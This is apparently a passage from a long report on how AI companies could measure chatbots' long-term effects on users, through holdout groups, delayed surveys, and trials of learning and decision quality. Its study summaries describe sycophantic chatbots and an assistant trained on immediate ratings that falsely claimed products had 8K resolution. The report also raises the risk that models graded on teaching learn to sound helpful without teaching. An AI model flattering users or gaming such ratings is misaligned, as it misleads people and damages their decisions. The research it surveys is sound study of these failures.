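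The groups can also mix because people switch devices and delete cookies, so some will see both versions, says Tim Stewart, a testing consultant whom CXL interviewed. If a fifth of the holdout group gets the feature anyway, a true effect of one point will look like 0.8 points. Companies can reduce this problem by assigning accounts rather than browsers to groups. They also have to count people who leave as not returning, since dropping them from the data would undo the random assignment. A group chosen three years ago contains no recent customers, who may respond differently. Facebook avoids this by continually adding new accounts to its ad-free group.

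The longer a holdout runs, the harder it is to say what caused the difference. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies keep updating the version everyone else has, and that algorithms change on their own as they learn from new data. If a team's twelve launches together raise retention by one point, one of them may still have done harm, and the company would need separate tests to find out which.

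Stewart adds that a holdout doesn't measure the value of A/B testing itself, because it compares the current product with an unchanged version. Without tests, the company would still have changed its product, and some of those changes would have helped.

### Whether a chatbot company could keep a holdout

No AI company appears to have published an account of a long-term holdout for its model's behavior, though companies may keep holdouts without announcing them. OpenAI has owned software that can run such holdouts since it bought Statsig. Leathern's *OpenAI and the (Ads) Lessons of Social Media* argues that the purchase gives OpenAI the means to develop an advertising business through experiments on its own users.

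The closest published studies are shorter. OpenAI and MIT's randomized trial lasted four weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, but nobody assigned them to use it, so the data can't show how it affected them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on long-term use of AI, cites a three-week experiment on how a sycophantic chatbot affects people's views of their relationships. It warns that participants drop out of studies with a fixed schedule and may behave differently because they know researchers are watching. A holdout in a real product would largely avoid both problems, since people would use the chatbot as they normally do.

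Keeping some users on an old model would be a poor way to run a long-term holdout. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 models, two GPT-6.1 models and agents that keep working between conversations, all introduced within five weeks in September and October 2026. A group that missed all of these would differ from other users in so many ways that researchers could learn little about the effect of any one change. OpenAI would also have to keep running the old model for a few people.

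A holdout group would also miss safety improvements. If OpenAI had excluded 1% of ChatGPT's users from its October 2025 update for people in distress, about 8 million people would have gone without that protection.

A chatbot's memory can also complicate the comparison. Suppose a chatbot has been warm toward a user for a year and has noted that she likes encouragement. If the company then gives both groups the same model, hers may stay warmer because of the notes. Any remaining difference between the groups will reflect what the chatbot stored as well as what users learned. Training the next model on everyone's ratings can also weaken the comparison by making the holdout group's chatbot warmer, since 99% of those ratings will come from people who had the warm version.

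### A holdout for one behavior

A chatbot company could withhold a single behavior from a holdout group while updating the underlying model for everyone. Suppose it wants to know how users respond over a year when the chatbot ends its answers with an offer such as "Shall I put this in a table?" It instructs the chatbot to make such offers to 99% of accounts but not to the other 1%, and it assigns new accounts in the same proportions. Both groups get every new model, feature and safety fix on the same day.

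A new model may follow the instruction differently, so the company grades a sample of answers from both groups after each release. If one model makes offers in 60% of answers for most users and 5% for the holdout group, and its successor makes them in 30% and 5%, the gap shrinks from 55 points to 25. A smaller effect on users might then be due to the chatbot making fewer offers rather than people growing used to them.

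After a year, the company can add a post-period like Google's by giving both groups the same instruction for several weeks. It can separate the effect of users' habits from that of the chatbot's stored notes by looking at people who had turned memory off before the test began. Random assignment makes these people comparable across the two groups, although they may not be typical of other users.

A warmer tone would be harder to withhold, unless it comes from one line in the system prompt that the company can leave out. If it comes from training, the company would have to train a plainer version of every new model for 1% of its users, or adjust the model's internal activity as Kirk and colleagues did.

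A large AI company could use this design. A holdout of 800,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users in late 2025, could detect a change of about 0.16 percentage points in a retention rate near 50%. Such a holdout is also easier to justify than Facebook's holdout from quality rules, because people in it would miss extra prompts or warmth rather than a protection.

A holdout can reveal harm only after launch, and by then nearly all the company's users may have had the new behavior for a year. If the company measures only return visits, it may miss the harm entirely, since people whom the chatbot flatters into bad decisions may keep coming back. The company would also have to compare how decisions turned out in the two groups, or ask people in both groups about their decisions later.

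## Delayed and reflective surveys

A company can look for harms that users discover later by surveying them some time after they receive an answer. These surveys can collect *delayed ratings*, which users give after learning what resulted from the answer, and *reflective ratings*, which users give after thinking the answer over, whether or not anything new has happened.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put $30,000 of savings into a friend's food truck. The chatbot calls the plan bold and well prepared, and he gives the answer five stars. That evening, he rereads the answer for a survey on whether it helped him think the decision through. He notices that the chatbot never asked how much he could afford to lose, and gives the answer three stars. He invests anyway. Nine months later, after the truck has closed, he gives the answer one star.

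The user's three-star rating required only time to think. His one-star rating depended on the news about the truck, but he could have given it in two seconds without reflecting. If the chatbot had invented a figure for the average food truck's profit, he might not have suspected it even after an evening of reflection. And if the truck had succeeded by luck, his delayed rating would have rewarded careless advice. Luck matters less in an A/B test because it should even out across many users.

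### Why behavior can reveal impulses

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how a company can misread its users even when it wants to please them. In their example, a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope that the host will take the bowl away. A host who watches only what guests eat will refill the bowl in either case.

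Their model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The user visits a platform and consumes one item after another, such as videos. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth *v* on average. It also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability *q*. System 1 pulls the user on to the next item with probability *p*, even if system 2 has had enough. The expected number of items in a visit is

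1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the user's expected net benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those the user consumed after wanting to stop. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose *v* is 1.4, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0. A visit lasts 5 items and gives the user a benefit of 2. Better videos that raise *q* to 5/6 lengthen the visit to 6 items and raise the benefit to 2.4. Cliffhangers that raise *p* to 0.5 also lengthen the visit to 6 items, but they cut the benefit to 1. A test that measures visit length would show the same gain from both changes. Stronger cliffhangers that raise *p* to 2/3 lengthen the visit to 7 items but leave no benefit. Engagement peaks there, because any further increase in *p* makes the user quit.

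Because surveys yield far less data than behavior, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement is a safe guide. If the changes that lengthen visits tend to lower reported satisfaction, the company should rely less on visit length. It can also ask users how much time they had wanted to spend. With the first set of cliffhangers, users wanted 5 items and consumed 6, and that gap measures how strong the pull is. Closing the gap would be a poor goal on its own, since the gap is zero for people who never visit.

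The model fits the man who regrets opening a companion app every night better than it fits the investor, because it assumes that people using system 2 know what a visit is worth on average. The investor's considered judgment can still rest on false information, which perhaps only later events will correct.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model on ratings given before and after the rater learned how the model's advice turned out. The model was an assistant that advised shoppers choosing among three products. It could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. Another language model played the shopper, decided what to buy, and judged which of two conversations had been better. In ordinary training, it judged as soon as it had decided, while in "hindsight" training it first learned whether the product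 met its needs.

The researchers scored the assistant's real usefulness by what the shopper bought. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 25% more than the lowest price scored 0.8. As ordinary training went on, satisfaction rose while usefulness fell below zero. For example, the assistant told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the products had 8K resolution, when none did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none did. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and reduced usefulness when the assistant recommended restaurants or courses.

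Two hundred people then tried the shopping assistants, 100 for each kind of training. They rated the assistant once after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Real usefulness | Regret rate |
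|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The worse assistant's first ratings are slightly higher. If that gap is real, a large enough A/B test on immediate ratings would lead a company to pick the wrong assistant. The second ratings differ so much that, by the usual sample-size rule, about 26 answers per group would give a test 80% power. A company could therefore learn a lot from a few delayed answers when two versions lead to very different outcomes.

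Liang and colleagues' explanation is that people who rate advice immediately must predict how things will turn out, and the assistant can make that prediction too hopeful. People who rate it after learning the outcome don't have to predict. A simulated outcome also works if it doesn't depend on the assistant's claims, because the assistant then gets no extra reward for exaggerating.

Shopping for a television is an easy case, though, because the participants had a single requirement, spent none of their own money, and found out within minutes whether they had chosen well. People who get career advice seldom find out so clearly whether it was good. Participants who didn't buy a television learned nothing new, so those the assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower their ratings.

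### What happened to people who followed a chatbot's advice

A survey can also ask users how they are doing rather than what they think of the chatbot. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better in the moment when they talked to a chatbot than when they wrote in a journal, but did not establish whether the benefit lasts.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The institute recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or a relationship. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about their well-being and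 what they had done.

Of the participants who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, and more than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. Right after the conversation, this group scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than the control group, which had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up the difference had disappeared, so the advice had brought no detectable benefit over the chat.

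People who said they had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. The gap was just as large in the control group, which received tips about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion lifts people's mood, or perhaps people who report following advice also tend to report feeling better. A company that surveyed only its advice users might have advertised the gap as a benefit of its advice.

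The control group also helps prevent false alarms. Between 6 and 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar whatever they had discussed. Someone surveying only advice users could have blamed the chatbot for changes that would have happened anyway.

Luettgau and colleagues studied one short conversation, with a filter that removed harmful replies before anyone saw them. Their result can't show what months of advice would do, or how a chatbot with weaker safeguards would affect someone in crisis.

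### What platforms learned by asking

Social networks and video sites have surveyed users about individual posts for years. Facebook, for example, has asked "Is this post worth your time?" Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2024 workshop with seven platforms, five of which were using such questions in ranking. Platforms usually ask a random sample of users, so the answers don't come mainly from the most active people, as likes and comments do. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

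These surveys are reflective at best. They interrupt scrolling and give the user a moment to think, but the user usually has no new information about the post.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, used this kind of question to test whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the ranking algorithm's top ten tweets and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

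Twitter's own experiments had shown that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. But users preferred the algorithm's tweets only slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological feed's. The political tweets it selected were also much angrier.

The researchers then reordered each person's tweets by stated preference. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets that attacked the reader's opponents hardly changed. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and few of those may have been polite ones from the other side. Still, people may prefer agreement even after thinking about it, so a reflective survey wouldn't necessarily steer a chatbot away from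 flattery.

The wording of a question matters too. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive answer options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

Broad questions are even harder to use. An internal Facebook document describes measures of how users feel about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about their general well-being and found no difference between users who had received a major ranking change and a holdout group that had gone without it for six months. Platforms had more success with narrow questions, such as whether strangers had sent a teenager unwanted messages. Similarly, a chatbot company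 could ask a tenant who had sought help with her lease whether her landlord released her from it, rather than how satisfied she is with her life.

### Who answers, and what they remember

Few people answer surveys. Suppose 60% of users say a month later that a chatbot's advice helped, and a new version lowers this to 58%. The company needs about 9,600 answers per group to detect the drop. If 3% of users reply, it has to send the survey to 320,000 people per group.

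The missing answers also distort the result if a version drives away the people it serves badly. The survey of Facebook users with and without ads has the same weakness. Some platforms ask about the previous session when a user reopens the app, which is easy to do but leaves out everyone who doesn't come back.

Researchers can follow people more closely than a company can, but they also lose many participants. Zhang and colleagues reached only 37% of their Character.AI users after a year and had to correct statistically for who dropped out. The British trial kept almost everyone for a few weeks, but its participants came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research.

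Those who do answer may misremember what the chatbot advised or whether they followed the advice. They may also defend a choice they can't undo. Someone who quit a job on a chatbot's advice has a motive to believe the advice was good, and that motive may grow stronger as the old job becomes harder to get back. A company can reduce this problem by asking for facts, such as whether the person has found other work, before asking whether the advice was good.

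People are also unreliable at explaining why something helped them. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), a sense of accountability helped explain why an AI system improved people's progress. But two weeks later, when participants described in their own words how helpful the system had been, only 13% of AI users mentioned accountability, about the same share as in the control group. The comments were more useful for finding out what was missing. The most common complaint was a lack of support such as reminders and check-ins, which people could hardly have judged on the first day.

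Delaying a survey doesn't help if respondents never learn that they were misinformed. For example, Claude users who had apparently come to hold false beliefs still gave high ratings. Loyal viewers also tend to rate their favorite YouTube stars highly in surveys regardless of the video's quality, according to Fortune (2019). YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and has human evaluators judge the accuracy of such material separately.

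Asking about users' lives can reveal harms that users don't connect to the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks, and surveys tracked their social lives as well as their opinions of the AI. The study found that the flattering chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. Comparing the groups could show this even if participants didn't realize the chatbot had flattered them.

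### When a model predicts the answers

Since few users answer surveys, platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It trains a model on these answers to predict ratings for all viewers, and holds back some answers to check the predictions.

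Facebook's short-video feed, Reels, asks a random sample of viewers "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on the answers improved engagement, retention and satisfaction.

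Survey answers are so sparse that the model also needs other information, and Meta (2026) gives it the feed's existing predictions of what users will do. The survey is meant to correct for likes and watch time, but the resulting score is calculated partly from predictions of behavior. Such scores can predict individual opinions poorly. At one platform in the workshop, the correlation between predicted and real answers was typically about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in real answers.

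A chatbot company could bring back the proxy in the same way by predicting the ratings users will give a month later partly from whether they said thank you. A more flattering version that earns more thanks would then get higher predicted ratings, even if users' real opinions a month later are the same or worse.

The company could catch the error by correcting the predictions with some users' real answers, as PPI++ does, but it would have to wait a month for those answers. A practical compromise is to launch the version based on the prediction, collect the delayed answers anyway, and withdraw the version if they contradict the prediction.

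### Whether AI products ask later

No maker of a general-purpose chatbot appears to have described a routine survey that asks users days or weeks later whether an answer helped, though a company could run one without announcing it. VICE's *ChatGPT Will Now Send You a Wellness Check* describes check-ins that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in August 2025, which appear during long conversations. These may prompt users to reflect, but they come too early to show how the advice turned out.

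Some specialized products contact people later. Penny, an AI-assisted texting system at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer center, messages patients every day while they take chemotherapy pills at home. The Association of American Medical Colleges reports that Penny asks about their medication, side effects and mood, and alerts staff if an answer is worrying. Penny is meant to care for patients, not to evaluate the AI, but it shows that an automated system can regularly ask people about their lives after they go home.

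Business chatbots also send follow-up messages, but to draw customers back into the conversation. Level Up Pipeline's *Conversation AI Auto Follow-up*, a software help page, describes a feature that writes to customers who have stopped replying. A chatbot that asked the tenant a week later how her landlord had responded would draw her back as a side effect, because she would have to return to answer. If only the new version in an A/B test sent such messages, its retention could rise even if its advice was worse.

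## Whether AI companies measure learning and decision quality

Surveys record what users think a chatbot did for them, and users can be wrong. A company could instead test what users know or check how their decisions turn out. *Learning* is what a person can do later without the chatbot, and *decision quality* is how good a person's choices are with the chatbot, compared with those of similar people without it.

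A tool can improve people's decisions without helping them learn. Suppose a bookkeeper makes four mistakes in 20 tax returns on her own and one with a chatbot's help. The chatbot has improved her decisions, but if she later does another 20 without it and again makes four mistakes, she hasn't learned anything. That may not bother her if she always has the chatbot, but she needs some knowledge of her own to notice when it is wrong.

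Researchers can judge people's decisions by their accuracy, their results or the people's *calibration*, which is how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Suppose people answer 65% of a set of medical questions correctly and feel 65% sure on average. With a chatbot, they answer 75% correctly but feel 95% sure. They have become more accurate but worse calibrated, so they may not seek a second opinion when they are wrong.

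### Practice scores and test scores in school math

An experiment at a high school in Turkey shows how far performance and learning can diverge. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, had students practice math on their own, with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers. The students then took a test without AI. The trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. KQED reports these results, relative to students who practiced without AI:

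| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% more | About the same |

A student who would have scored 60 on the test after practicing alone would score about 50 after practicing with the ordinary chatbot. A school that judged this chatbot by practice scores would have adopted it even though it reduced learning. But a company using practice scores to choose between the two chatbots would have picked the tutoring version, which was also better for learning. Practice scores can therefore rank two versions correctly and still greatly overstate how much students learn from either one.

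Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, so asking them wouldn't have solved the problem.

The test came soon after practice, so it doesn't show what students remembered months later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 students that checked memory twice. Students who used AI scored 89% on the coding tasks, compared with 69% for those who didn't. Right after the session, 24% of the AI group couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the other group. At the second check, the figures were 41% and 4%. Recalling a line is a narrow test, though, since a programmer can understand a program without remembering its wording.

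Ordinary product data would miss most effects on learning and decision quality. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage records show people applying skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but in far fewer people.

### Company studies of learning

Anthropic has published a controlled study of this kind. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that would write all the code on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

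The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could explain that difference. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned.

Results varied widely within the AI group. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%, while four who repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code averaged 24%. A company that counted follow-up questions as a sign of learning would confuse these last two groups. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts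 might have learned more anyway.

Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes later can't determine how AI affects skills in the long run. The study also compared AI with no AI, and the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so its results are little evidence of which version of Claude teaches people more.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's study mode, a set of instructions that makes the chatbot guide students through a problem step by step. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Two groups could use different variants of study mode, and a third, the control group, used Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the scores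 were indistinguishable, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

As OpenAI describes it, the trial had no group that used ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether students learn more with study mode than with the standard product. Students choose between the two when they open the app, and the experiment in Turkey suggests that the difference in learning could be large.

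Google has run trials in schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes one that Google and Eedi, a math learning platform, ran with 165 British students. When students in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly connected them to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it. Other students received a written hint.

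| Help after a mistake | Correct on the second try | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat hints by about 26 percentage points on the question the student had just missed, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. As in the study in Turkey, the help looked far more valuable on the immediate measure than on the later one.

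LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* reported the lead as a finding that students "were" more likely to solve new problems, but the trial estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. The result also applies only to LearnLM under supervision. Tutors rewrote or edited about a quarter of its messages, most often because it kept asking questions for too long and frustrated students.

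A larger trial followed in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that randomly chosen classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Their test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than other classes' scores, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

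Stronger students gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below. The trial tested a package that included tablets or computers, work in pairs and lessons that teachers planned around Gemini, so the model may not have caused all of the gains.

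Eedi's *Launched* describes a second British trial, which covers 1,525 students at ten schools over 12 weeks and uses another company's test. Its results should be more precise than those of the first trial.

### A study of medical decisions

OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, studied decisions by working clinicians. Penda's AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians have to read a red warning but can overrule it.

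*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who had it.

This improvement required more than good advice. During the first month, clinicians often ignored sound warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. The 13% reduction came after Penda had made the tool faster and begun coaching clinicians to act on its warnings. GPT-4o would have scored the same on a benchmark of medical knowledge in both periods.

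The tool's records also contain evidence of learning. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the tool's first check of at least one part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%. For the other clinicians, the software recorded warnings without displaying them, and the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Some of the drop may have come from clinicians learning to write notes that the tool wouldn't flag. Still, the comparison shows that a company can look for learning in usage data if it records what people do before the AI helps them.

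The patients' own reports were less conclusive. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60% of patients didn't respond to the follow-up call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested nearly the same tool with patients' results as the main outcome. Their trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers again judged decisions in the AI group to be better, with 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis. Patients were equally satisfied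 in both groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the better decisions.

Better decisions may have helped some patients without detectably changing the overall result, because treatment rarely failed in either group. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 78,000 patients per group. The number would be higher because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

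The AI companies had a hand in most of these studies, but outsiders sometimes judged the outcomes.

| Study | Who ran or funded it | Who or what measured the outcome | Who analyzed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers learning Trio | Anthropic | Quiz with scoring rules registered in advance | Anthropic researchers |
| Study mode | OpenAI | Exams in two subjects | OpenAI |
| British tutoring | Google and Eedi | Questions on Eedi's platform | Google and Eedi |
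| Sierra Leone | Google and Fab AI | Tests that an outside firm wrote and scored | Google and Fab AI |
| First Penda study | OpenAI | Physicians whom OpenAI selected | Penda and OpenAI |
| Second Penda trial | Gates Foundation | Six independent Kenyan physicians | Researchers without OpenAI's involvement |

OpenAI did provide computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, and two authors of the second trial hold stock options in Penda.

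Shen and Tamkin cite a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University in which office workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. But a survey of effort can't show whether the workers' skills or decisions got worse.

### From published studies to launch decisions

These studies show that companies can measure learning and decision quality. To tell whether the results affect products, one would also need to know what companies test before a release and which results can stop the release.

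Before releasing a model, a company can grade its teaching more easily than it can track what its students learn. Google found that Gemini, when used in Sierra Leone, asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. A company could calculate such figures for a new model from simulated conversations. But students can still learn little from a model that asks good questions if they get bored or guess.

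OpenAI is building a broader system, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group. The suite uses AI to find moments of learning in students' conversations, grades how well the model taught, and tracks whether a student's persistence and study habits change. It also includes standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and can include exam scores from schools. OpenAI says it wants to use the results to improve its models. A study in Estonia will follow nearly 20,000 students for several months.

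Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is skeptical of a company that invents a new measure to show that its own product works. The standard tests and exams partly answer that objection because OpenAI doesn't write them. The AI grades are more vulnerable because if OpenAI trains models to earn high grades for teaching, the models may learn to sound like good tutors without teaching students more.

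OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train study mode's behavior into its main models once it had learned what works through "iteration and student feedback". Feedback can reveal confusing explanations, but the students in Turkey would have given a misleading account of how much they had learned.

Most of the measures that companies say can block a launch concern the model's answers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Such checks protect users' decisions indirectly, since a user may act on false information. GitHub checks whether code a programmer accepts is still there after five minutes, but not whether the programmer understands it.

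OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have publicly named users' learning or the quality of users' decisions as a launch criterion or guardrail. They may have unpublished internal measures.

### Stated aims and disclosed metrics

The companies state aims that the metrics they disclose don't measure. In its 2025 statement on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI said the chatbot should help people think through a personal decision, such as whether to end a relationship, instead of deciding for them. But the only measure it named was return visits, which can't show whether someone thought the decision through or whether it turned out well.

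Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection, which depends on the user's goals. A shop owner who needs a website may be happy never to learn programming, while a student who submits the same code may later regret having learned nothing. Anthropic could check whether Claude meets this standard by asking both users months later whether they are glad they relied on it, and by testing what the student can do alone.

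AI companies tend to report user counts to investors. Alphabet, for example, said in its October 2025 earnings release that the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users. Investors want to know how large a business is, so the choice of figure is weak evidence of what product teams measure.

### Outside demands for records

Governments can demand records that companies don't publish. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The FTC issued the orders as part of an industry study, without accusing any of the seven of breaking the law.

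A June 2026 subpoena from state attorneys general covers retention and sycophancy. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, but no court had ruled on their allegations at the time of filing. Internal records could show whether anyone compared return rates with harm to users, and whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. They may reveal less about learning, which the subpoena does not name.

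### Why companies find these outcomes hard to use

Learning takes a long time to measure. According to the SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, OpenAI says some of its questions about learning "may take years to answer well", and it plans shorter studies to provide earlier signals. Models change much faster. During the trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro after six weeks, so the result can't be attributed to either model alone. It may still apply to later models if they teach in a similar way.

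Outcomes are also private. A chatbot company can see a student's questions but usually not their exam results, and it can't see whether a patient recovered. Collecting that information requires consent and often a partner such as a school or clinic. People tested at home can also ask a chatbot for the answers. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

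People also want different things from a chatbot. OpenAI says there will be "no silver bullet" in deciding what to optimize for, because improving one ability, such as short-term recall, may weaken another, such as persistence. A chatbot that turned every request into a lesson would annoy the shop owner, and it could annoy students too, as LearnLM's persistent questions did.

These are good reasons not to judge every change by what all users learn, but weaker reasons not to test a sample of volunteers before a major release. Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 0.74 standard deviations in quiz scores between programmers with and without AI. To detect a gap a tenth as large between two versions of an assistant, a company would need about 2,900 people per group. Paying each participant $150, as Shen and Tamkin did, would cost about $880,000. The quiz would measure only what people had learned that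 day, but the company could pay some of them to take another quiz three months later.
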